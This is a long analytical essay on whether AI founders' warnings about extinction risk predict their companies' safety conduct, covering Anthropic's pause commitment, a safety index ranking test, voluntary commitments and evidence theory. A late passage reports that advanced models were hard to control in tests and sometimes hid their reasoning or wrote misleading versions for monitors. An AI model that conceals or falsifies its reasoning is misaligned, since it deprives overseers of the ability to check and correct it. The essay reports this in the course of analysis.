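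Amodei still thinks pausing in 2023 would have made little sense. He compares studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The comparison fits the founders' view that safety research needs advanced models, but it also suggests that being at the frontier in 2023 was less useful for safety than they had implied.

The November essay outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, lists its five parts:

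- Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would have to wait, probably for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
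- Models that reached certain capabilities could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

The last part resembles the promise Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would bind competitors too. One would expect this from founders who sincerely believed the collective-action argument, but it doesn't prove sincerity, because a large company can also benefit from rules that smaller rivals find expensive. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. A company seeking only light rules would more likely ask Congress to override the states.

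Anthropic also took some steps alone. It postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and moved more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable.

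A forecaster relying on the prospectus would probably not have expected the training delay. Mowshowitz had read the October version to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if its rivals did too. He also took recursive self-improvement to be Anthropic's core business plan, whereas Amodei had written in September that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Prospective investors and readers of Amodei's essays seem to have formed different impressions of the company.

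A six-week delay is a real concession if competitors are only months behind, as Amodei argues. But outsiders can't tell how much progress Anthropic gave up. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to do much damage. Amodei also described the voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

The 14-day wait is a smaller concession. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by about four months. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part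 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that safety would take many years of slowdown, so companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments seek an international agreement.

### Which statements helped a forecaster

The founders' belief about danger was a good predictor of Anthropic's safety research and of how much it would disclose about risk, but a poor predictor of whether it would stop, which their theory of action predicted better. Anthropic has delayed and withheld models but has not stopped competing. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critical essay on LessWrong, describes the company's strategy as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then using its lead to pause for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

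The pause commitment was the least stable of the founders' statements and lasted less than two and a half years. Broken promises are easier to detect than changed beliefs, but this promise also conflicted with the founders' theory of action, because pausing alone could have made Anthropic lose its place at the frontier. Anyone who noticed the conflict in 2023 had good reason to doubt that the promise would last.

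The promise still affected what the company did. The old policy required protections against chemical and biological weapons, and Karnofsky has described how much work it took to build them. Version 3.0 keeps those protections as a minimum, whatever competitors do.

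## Comparing AI developers with their founders' statements

Testing whether AI companies are generally more careful when their founders are alarmed about AI requires comparing them with companies whose founders are not, so Anthropic's history is not enough. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison. Its summer edition grades nine developers from the United States, China and Europe. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI.

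### How the index works

Researchers at the institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026. They relied mostly on what companies publish, along with benchmark results, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The indicators fall into six domains:

- *Risk assessment* covers how companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders test them too.
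- *Current harms* covers results on safety benchmarks, publicly reported incidents, user privacy and military use.
- *Safety frameworks* covers published policies for handling severe risks.
- *Existential safety* covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- *Governance and accountability* covers legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- *Information sharing* covers openness about models and incidents, and what companies and their leaders say about risk and regulation.

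Seven outside experts gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0. No company scored higher than a C+.

| Rank | Company | Score | Leader | Public position on extinction risk | Alarmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | 2.66 | Dario Amodei | Signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI | Yes |
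| 2 | OpenAI | 2.28 | Sam Altman | Called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence (2015) | Yes |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Demis Hassabis | Signed the 2023 statement | Yes |
| 4 | Meta | 1.32 | Mark Zuckerberg | Called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid (2016) | No |
| 5 | Z.ai | 0.88 | Peng Zhang | Signed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now (2025) | Unclear |
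| 6 | Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Several | Rarely discuss the subject in public | No |
| 7 | xAI | 0.65 | Elon Musk | Told senators there was some chance that AI "will kill us all" (2023) | Yes |
| 8 | DeepSeek | 0.47 | Liang Wenfeng | Rarely speaks in public | No |
| 9 | Mistral | 0.33 | Arthur Mensch | Said warnings of extreme risk are often "distraction tactics" (2026) | No |

### A small test

The last column is this report's addition, not part of the index, and is used for a small test of whether alarmed leaders run higher-ranked companies. A leader counts as alarmed if they have publicly treated AI as something that could wipe out humanity. The evidence comes from Lovely's collection and the statements that the Future of Life Institute compiled for its winter and summer editions.

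Suppose first that only Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk count as alarmed. Their companies rank first, second, third and seventh. If each of these four companies is compared with each of the other five, the alarmed leader's company ranks higher in 17 of the 20 pairs. In the three exceptions, xAI ranks below Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

Chance alone could produce such a result. Four companies can be placed among nine ranks in 126 ways, and seven of those favor the alarmed leaders at least this much. If alarm had nothing to do with the ranking, a result this strong would therefore occur about 5.6% of the time, slightly above the 5% threshold that many researchers use for statistical significance.

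Some of the coding is debatable. Zhang signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. That is a stronger demand than any of the four alarmed leaders had made, but a person could sign it for reasons other than concern about extinction. Counting Alibaba Cloud's leaders as unalarmed treats their silence as an opinion. The same objection applies to Liang, since Beijing reportedly told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval. A stricter coder might drop Altman from the alarmed group because he has sounded more optimistic in recent years than in 2015.

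| Version of the test | Pairs favoring the alarmed leader | Arrangements at least this favorable |
|---|---|---|
| Four alarmed leaders, nine companies | 17 of 20 | 7 of 126 (5.6%) |
| Zhang also counts as alarmed | 17 of 20 | 7 of 126 (5.6%) |
| Without Alibaba Cloud | 14 of 16 | 4 of 70 (5.7%) |
| Without Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek | 10 of 12 | 4 of 35 (11%) |
| Altman doesn't count as alarmed | 13 of 18 | 16 of 84 (19%) |
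| Only the five companies with American owners | 3 of 4 | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The alarmed leaders' companies rank higher in every version, but the evidence ranges from suggestive to nearly worthless. The last row weakens the result most. All four alarmed leaders run American-owned companies, while four of the other five companies are Chinese or French, so the test can't separate the effect of a leader's beliefs from that of the company's country. Chinese developers work under binding rules and make fewer voluntary safety commitments, and the index mostly rewards disclosure. Among the American-owned companies, the result depends entirely on Meta's rank.

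### Reasons to distrust the result

Nine companies are too few for firm conclusions, and the lower scores are close together. Scoring a quarter of a point higher would have put xAI fifth and changed the 5.6% to 1.6%, while scoring a quarter of a point lower would have put it eighth and changed the figure to 9.5%. The institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a gap of that size is meaningful. Anyone who classifies the leaders today also knows how their companies rank, and may unconsciously settle doubtful cases in favor of the expected answer.

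Resources are another possible explanation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can pay for large safety teams and outside testing that Mistral probably can't afford. Money could explain why the top three are so far ahead of the smallest companies, but it doesn't explain the whole ranking, because Meta and Alibaba are rich too.

The graders also share the alarmed leaders' concern. David Krueger, one of the seven experts, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed, and the institute organized the 2025 call that Zhang signed. A panel that cared mainly about privacy or children's safety might have chosen other indicators, and a leader who fears extinction is more likely to fund the research this panel wanted. The grades for current harms are a partial check because they depend more on benchmarks and incidents than on plans for future AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and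 Google DeepMind still get the highest grades for current harms, but xAI gets an F, as does Mistral.

The test is also partly circular, because leaders' statements about extreme risk counted toward a company's grade in the winter 2025 edition and still do in the summer edition. When the experts graded information sharing, they saw pages of quotations from Amodei, Altman, Musk and other leaders. A separate indicator in the same domain records who endorsed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

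The direct effect of those two indicators is probably small. They are two of the ten in their domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. If a grader weighted the ten equally, going from the worst mark to the best on both would add about 0.14 points, less than the 0.18 between xAI and DeepSeek, the smallest gap that matters to the test. The four alarmed leaders' companies would also still rank first, second, third and seventh if the average excluded the whole domain. An indirect effect is harder to rule out, because an expert who has read a founder's warnings may judge the rest of the company's record more generously.

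### Elon Musk and xAI

In the December 2025 edition, which left out Mistral, the companies of the four alarmed leaders took the top four places. xAI was fourth and Meta sixth, but by July 2026 Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had fallen to seventh. Musk continued to warn about AI during this period, telling the jury in his lawsuit against OpenAI that it "could kill us all".

Musk's warnings go back further than those of almost any other technology executive. He called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, and Dawn (2026) notes that he backed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call to halt AI development for six months. *Genius Makers*, quoted by Lovely, recounts that Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner and tried to convince him that superintelligence was far off. Musk replied, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," but nobody present could quite tell whether he meant it or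 was posturing.

The panel found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The company's framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities but includes no procedure for deciding on release when a model crosses one, and it doesn't identify who would make that decision. The panel also cited reports that people had used xAI's model, Grok, to generate sexual abuse images of children and to undress people in photographs, including minors. For the first time, xAI did not answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered its grades. In its favor, it publishes many of Grok's instructions and signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

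One explanation is that Musk never believed what he said. Another is that he sincerely feared AGI in other people's hands, since someone who thinks the main danger is the wrong person winning will put more effort into catching up than into testing. It is less likely that he lacked the power to act on his beliefs, because he runs the company.

### Mark Zuckerberg and Meta

Zuckerberg's skepticism was publicly known when Meta rose in the ranking. In 2024 he described deceptive AI as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said Meta focused on the risks it could already see. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called worries about existential risk "complete B.S."

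Meta nevertheless published a more detailed safety framework, which now addresses loss of control over AI. It tested its models more thoroughly, offered rewards to outsiders who found flaws that could lead to catastrophe, and answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute dates the change in tone to a reshuffle of Meta's leadership in 2025. LeCun left that November. The new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had argued before joining that superintelligence could help rogue actors build biological weapons. A forecaster would have learned more from Wang's appointment than from Zuckerberg's old interviews, although Zuckerberg presumably approved it.

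Regulation explains the companies' safety frameworks at least as well as their founders' worldviews do. Five of the nine companies, including Meta and xAI, published or updated frameworks as deadlines approached under American and European law. Those deadlines would help explain why Meta and xAI both have frameworks despite their founders' opposite views, but not why Meta's was better than xAI's.

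Zuckerberg's belief in building first and fixing problems as they appear fits Meta's rise better than his opinion of the danger does. A company run that way would do little about a distant risk and more as the risk came closer. His April 2024 remarks about existential risks also covered only what developers would build in the following year, so they didn't imply that Meta would ignore those risks permanently.

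Meta placed fourth, but its score of 1.32 is only a D+. The panel gave it a D- for current harms, and one expert cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. The experts also criticized Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from disparaging it. A prediction that a skeptical founder would run a weak safety program would have been roughly correct.

### What alarmed leaders' companies lobbied for

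California's SB 1047 allows a closer comparison because several companies took positions on it at about the same time. The bill, considered in 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful models to follow safety rules, including outside evaluations and incident reporting. According to the Future of Life Institute, Musk supported it. Amodei objected at first but concluded, after the bill was amended, that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta opposed it.

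The leaders' alarm did not predict those positions, since two of the four alarmed leaders favored the bill and the other two leaders' companies opposed it. Hassabis may have had little say, because Google, the parent company, has its own reasons to lobby and decides how to do it. OpenAI has no comparable parent company, but it argued that the rules would hinder innovation, and a founder could believe that while still fearing extinction.

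The companies' later conduct was just as mixed. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped start a political fund that has raised more than $125 million. The fund opposes regulation it considers burdensome, including mandatory safety testing before release. OpenAI says it doesn't directly finance any such fund. In 2026, it endorsed an Illinois safety bill that a trade association representing Google and Meta opposed.

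The institute concluded that what the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say is "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This is consistent with the ranking test, because a company can be more careful than most of its competitors and still be much less careful than its leader's statements imply.

Companies whose leaders all sound alarmed about AI also differed in a test of their safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the models from Anthropic and OpenAI withstood attacks that broke the models from Google and xAI for under $300 each.

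### Sixteen companies and one set of promises

When several companies make the same promises, those promises are easier to compare than their founders' beliefs. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to accept eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Their commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks and reporting on their models' limits. The companies also agreed to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's safeguards.

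In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications for evidence that it had met each one. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies had made essentially the same promises, so knowing that a company had signed did not help predict whether it would score high or low.

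The founders' and chief executives' views on extinction don't predict the companies' scores well either. Six companies scored at least 60%: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Leaders of the first three have warned of extinction, while Nadella, Zuckerberg and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, have mostly played the danger down. All six companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for sharing information about AI risks, and were among the first seven to sign. The seventh, Inflection, scored below 60%. Size and experience in building large models could explain both the six companies' membership and their scores.

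The companies scored lowest by far on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven of the 16 scored zero. The promise made little sense for some of them, because they mostly use other companies' models, or for Meta, which was giving away the weights of its Llama models. A careful company also has good reason to publish little about its security.

That last problem affects the whole study, which measures disclosure up to the end of 2024 rather than safety. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which could be because of decoupling or because the company kept its word without publishing anything about it. Apple had only five months after signing to produce such evidence. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies had mostly not promised to publish what they did, and recommend that future commitments require it. The scores also don't cover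 xAI, which was not among the 16 companies, or how any of the companies behaved after 2024.

### When every leader calls for a slowdown

By mid-2026 the leaders' public positions had moved closer together. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that everyone at the frontier agreed third parties should test AI systems, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In July employees of rival companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Notebookcheck reported that the signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic then backed the statement as companies.

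The companies could agree on a slowdown partly because none of them had to slow down first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. Earlier that summer, the Future of Life Institute similarly observed that the companies' statements endorsed a pause only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

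Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounts how the heads of four competing developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. Amodei published his proposals at 10 a.m. Musk, who had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

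The four leaders who endorsed the slowdown run companies that had ranked first, second, third and seventh in the index two months earlier. Since all four took the same position, their endorsements can't explain differences between their companies. The endorsements may still matter, because public agreement among rivals could make a law or a joint pause more likely, but either would change the conditions for all the companies at once.

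The leaders also had a reason to agree regardless of what they believed. Members of Congress were demanding action two months before an election, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. Endorsing a slower pace, on terms the companies helped to write, may have looked like the best way to avoid harsher restrictions. But Altman said in an interview released that day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Putting off a large share sale is a bigger sacrifice than posting agreement with a competitor, although a company may have several reasons to do it.

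David Sacks, a former Trump administration official and a critic of the plan, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect them from competitors. Failing to slow down wouldn't prove that, because the collective-action problem also discourages companies from acting alone. But the four companies could differ in whether they slow down voluntarily, and their leaders' agreement on September 12 doesn't indicate which would do so first.

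## How much weight to give a founder's statement

A statement, such as the four leaders' endorsement of a slower pace, is evidence that a company will act safely only if companies that would do so are more likely to make the statement than companies that would not. Statisticians measure this with a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a competing hypothesis is true.

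A likelihood ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help to choose between the two hypotheses, however striking it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of a prosecutor in a child-abuse case who points out that the child rocks back and forth, which only 3% of non-abused children do. If 3% of abused children rock too, the rocking is no evidence of abuse. Similarly, founders rarely warn that their own product could kill everyone, but such a warning is informative only if careless founders give it less often than careful ones.

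### A worked example

Suppose an investor wants to know whether an AI developer would delay a profitable release to fix a safety problem. All the numbers here are invented. The investor starts from a 30% chance, based on how similar companies behave. Founders voice concern about safety at 90% of the companies that would delay and at 60% of those that would not. Half of the companies that would delay have already made a costly delay, compared with 10% of the others. Among 100 such companies, the numbers would be:

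| Evidence | Companies that would delay | Companies that would not | Chance of a delay, given this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Founder voices concern | 27 | 42 | 39% |
| Founder does not | 3 | 28 | 10% |
| Costly past delay | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| No such delay | 15 | 63 | 19% |

Multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio gives the same results. A 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. The founder's concern has a ratio of 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the odds from 0.43 to 0.64, a 39% chance. The past delay has a ratio of 50/10, or 5, which raises the odds from 0.43 to 2.14, a 68% chance.

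It is easy to confuse the 90% with the 39%. Nearly all the companies that would delay have founders who voice concern, but most companies whose founders voice concern would still not delay. Lawyers call this confusion the prosecutor's fallacy. The example also shows that silence can be more informative than speech. When most founders voice concern, one more expression of it changes little, but a founder who says nothing stands out. (Real founders may keep quiet for other reasons, such as government pressure.)

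If a company has both a worried founder and a costly past delay, the investor might multiply the two ratios to get 7.5, which would raise the forecast to 76%. This works only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both among companies that would delay and among those that would not. In each group, companies with worried founders must be no more likely than the rest to have delayed before. Otherwise, *Probability and Evidence* (Mortera and Dawid, 2008) explains, each new item has to be assessed in light of the evidence already counted. Companies usually explain a delay by talking about danger. If every company with a past delay had also voiced concern, the statement would add nothing once the investor knew about the delay, and the forecast would stay at 68%.

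Treating related pieces of evidence as independent can do serious harm. A pediatrician told an English court that a baby in a family like the defendant's had a 1 in 8,543 chance of dying of sudden infant death syndrome. He multiplied that figure by itself and put the chance of two such deaths at 1 in 73 million, but shared genes or surroundings could make both deaths more likely. The jury convicted the mother of murder, and an appeal court later reversed the verdict. Evidence about AI companies often overlaps too. Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay in his November 2026 essay, the second of two on pacing the frontier, so a forecaster should not count the essay and the delay as separate reasons for confidence.

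Nobody knows the real percentages for AI developers, but a forecaster can try a range of them. From a starting chance of 10%, the founder's concern raises the forecast to 14% and the past delay raises it to 36%. From 50%, the concern raises it to 60% and the delay raises it to 83%. The past delay matters more in every case, so the investor can decide which evidence to look for without settling on a starting figure.

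### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if making it does not directly change what anyone gains or loses, but such a statement can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant who knows her ability when the employer does not. She has no reason to lie if high ability would leave her bored in an easy job and low ability would leave her overwhelmed in a hard one. If she wants the better-paid hard job regardless of her ability, her claim to be able is uninformative because she would make it whether or not it was true. If she is tempted to exaggerate only a little, a vague claim can be more credible than a precise one. She would exaggerate a precise figure, but claiming the next broad level of ability might put her in a job she can't do.

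Founders' statements to regulators are usually weak evidence of their intentions, because careful and careless founders both want to look careful. Statements meant to attract recruits are harder to judge. A founder who intends to race has some reason not to hire people who would resign over it, so a cautious statement may be sincere. But a founder may want scarce researchers regardless of the researchers' beliefs, and Sutskever's private email about openness shows that OpenAI's founders did think about which public positions would attract staff.

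A *costly signal* is an act or promise that someone without the professed belief would lose too much by imitating. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes four ways to make a signal costly. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink money into a testing facility, for example. It can take on installment costs, which fall due later, such as by agreeing to ongoing checks on its systems. Or it can accept reducible costs, which it incurs up front but may recover, such as by investing in models whose workings are easier to understand.

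*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, found in a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament that both tied hands and sunk costs shaped judgments of resolve. That doesn't show that the judgments were accurate. Anthropic tied its hands with its pause commitment in 2023 but withdrew the commitment in 2026, so a promise of this kind constrains a company only to the extent that the reaction to breaking it would hurt the company.

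It can be hard to estimate how much a company gave up to send a signal, even after the fact. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public because it was so skilled at cyberattacks. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defenses first. Holding back a model can be expensive. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that AI companies have only a few months after a release before competitors squeeze their profit margins, and that every week of delay uses up some of that time.

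But The State of AI, a trade publication, argues that restricting the model made Anthropic look serious to the security teams that vet suppliers for large businesses. A company that cared only about those customers might have done the same, which lowers the likelihood ratio. The decision is still better evidence than a speech, because Anthropic gave up public sales immediately, with no guarantee that its reputation would make up for them.

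### Ranking the evidence

Any ranking of the main kinds of evidence is a matter of judgment. For predicting whether a developer will accept a loss for the sake of safety, a reasonable order starts with the most useful:

1. Past decisions under pressure come first because they are most like the decision in question. They are worth most if the same people are still in charge and a competitor stood to gain from the company's caution. A delay is weak evidence if the product wasn't ready anyway.
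2. Outside audits can find out whether a company follows its own rules, including those it would rather not discuss. Their value depends on who chooses the auditors, what they can see and whether they can publish bad news. They rank below past decisions because they mostly show what a company does now, which may change when caution becomes more expensive.
3. Binding legal structures can outlast a founder's change of mind, but only if someone outside the founder's control has the power and the motive to enforce them. Many structures settle who decides without settling what they will decide.
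4. Statements against interest deserve weight because a careless company has little reason to make them. Farrell and Rabin suggest that listeners ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" If the only plausible answer is that it's true, the statement is good evidence. A warning of catastrophe often fails this test, since it can also make a product sound powerful.
5. Specific statements about what a company will do, and when, come next. They have a better specificity match with the decision, and outsiders can check them later.
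6. General statements of concern come last because they are compatible with almost any decision.

This order can change, because a law that lets a regulator block a release could matter more than anything the company has done. Supporting such a law is weaker evidence than being subject to it. An analysis from Fudan University quotes Amodei telling investors that Anthropic helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. That support is more informative than a speech in favor of regulation, but it puts the company at less of a disadvantage than a promise to act alone would, because the laws bind competitors too.

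The wording of a promise also limits what anyone can learn from it. The first White House commitments, in July 2023, covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a precise goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that companies report, six months after signing, what they have done and what they changed because of the commitment. Reporting those changes would help distinguish promises that affect conduct from promises to do what a company had already planned.

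### What employees know

Employees know things that rarely appear in public documents, such as which tests the company skipped and who overruled whom. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 24, 2026), Mills reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. The most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

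Both companies replied. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". It also pointed to its recent training delay. That delay deserves more weight than the rest of the two replies because Anthropic had already decided on it, while "could" and "may" don't commit either company to anything.

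The employees' accounts are partly statements against interest, because anyone who owns shares could lose money if investors took the warnings seriously. But two dozen sources, not all of them necessarily employees, can't show how common these views are among thousands of staff. A careful company may also have more worried employees than a careless one, because it hires people who care about safety. The fear that executives will put profits first is more informative than general alarm, because it concerns how the company makes decisions. Specific testimony would be better still, such as an account of the last time someone objected to a release and what happened to the release and the objector.

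Even a company full of responsible people can act irresponsibly without anyone planning it. Financially, a company can lose no more than everything it has, so it loses as much by going bankrupt as by destroying the world. If moving slowly would probably bankrupt the company and racing is less likely to cause a catastrophe, racing is the better financial choice. Employees who would prefer caution may be unable to secure it. The company can replace one engineer who refuses a task, so engineers may each go along with a project they could have stopped by refusing together. The company may also tend to hire people who worry less or rarely speak up, and few staff may have enough information to judge the whole risk.

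One objection is that many employees may sincerely support taking the risk, because they think a less careful rival would take their company's place if it failed. In that case the company isn't overriding their judgment. But employees at several competing companies seem to believe their own employer is more careful than its rivals, and they can't all be right. Another objection is that skilled staff are expensive to replace, which gives them power. Google's employees used that power in 2018, when their protests over Project Maven helped change the company's weapons policy. The argument is also hard to disprove, because if a company doesn't fire dissenters, a critic can always suggest that it discourages them in some subtler way.

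A forecaster shouldn't judge a company by how worried its founder sounds or how conscientious its employees seem. Employees are most useful as witnesses to particular decisions.

### Why founders' statements are still useful

A new company has no past delays to examine and perhaps nothing to audit, so a founder's statement may be the only evidence investors and recruits have when deciding whether to invest or join. In the worked example, the founder's concern raised the forecast by only nine percentage points, but learning about it takes almost no effort. Founders also usually have the most power to act on their statements when the company is new.

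Statements also give critics a standard to hold the company to. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their promises, taking the wording of each indicator directly from the commitments. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticized Amodei's 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI. Because Anthropic had promised to pause, it had to explain why it dropped that commitment. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) relays a spokeswoman's explanation that policymakers had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth, while discussions of safety had made little progress at the federal level.

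Founders might conclude that it is safer to promise nothing. Wang and colleagues also warn that a public commitment can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing, so more promises would not necessarily be an improvement. But if investors and regulators treat a founder's silence about danger as a bad sign, which seems right given the invented numbers, saying nothing will have drawbacks for founders too.
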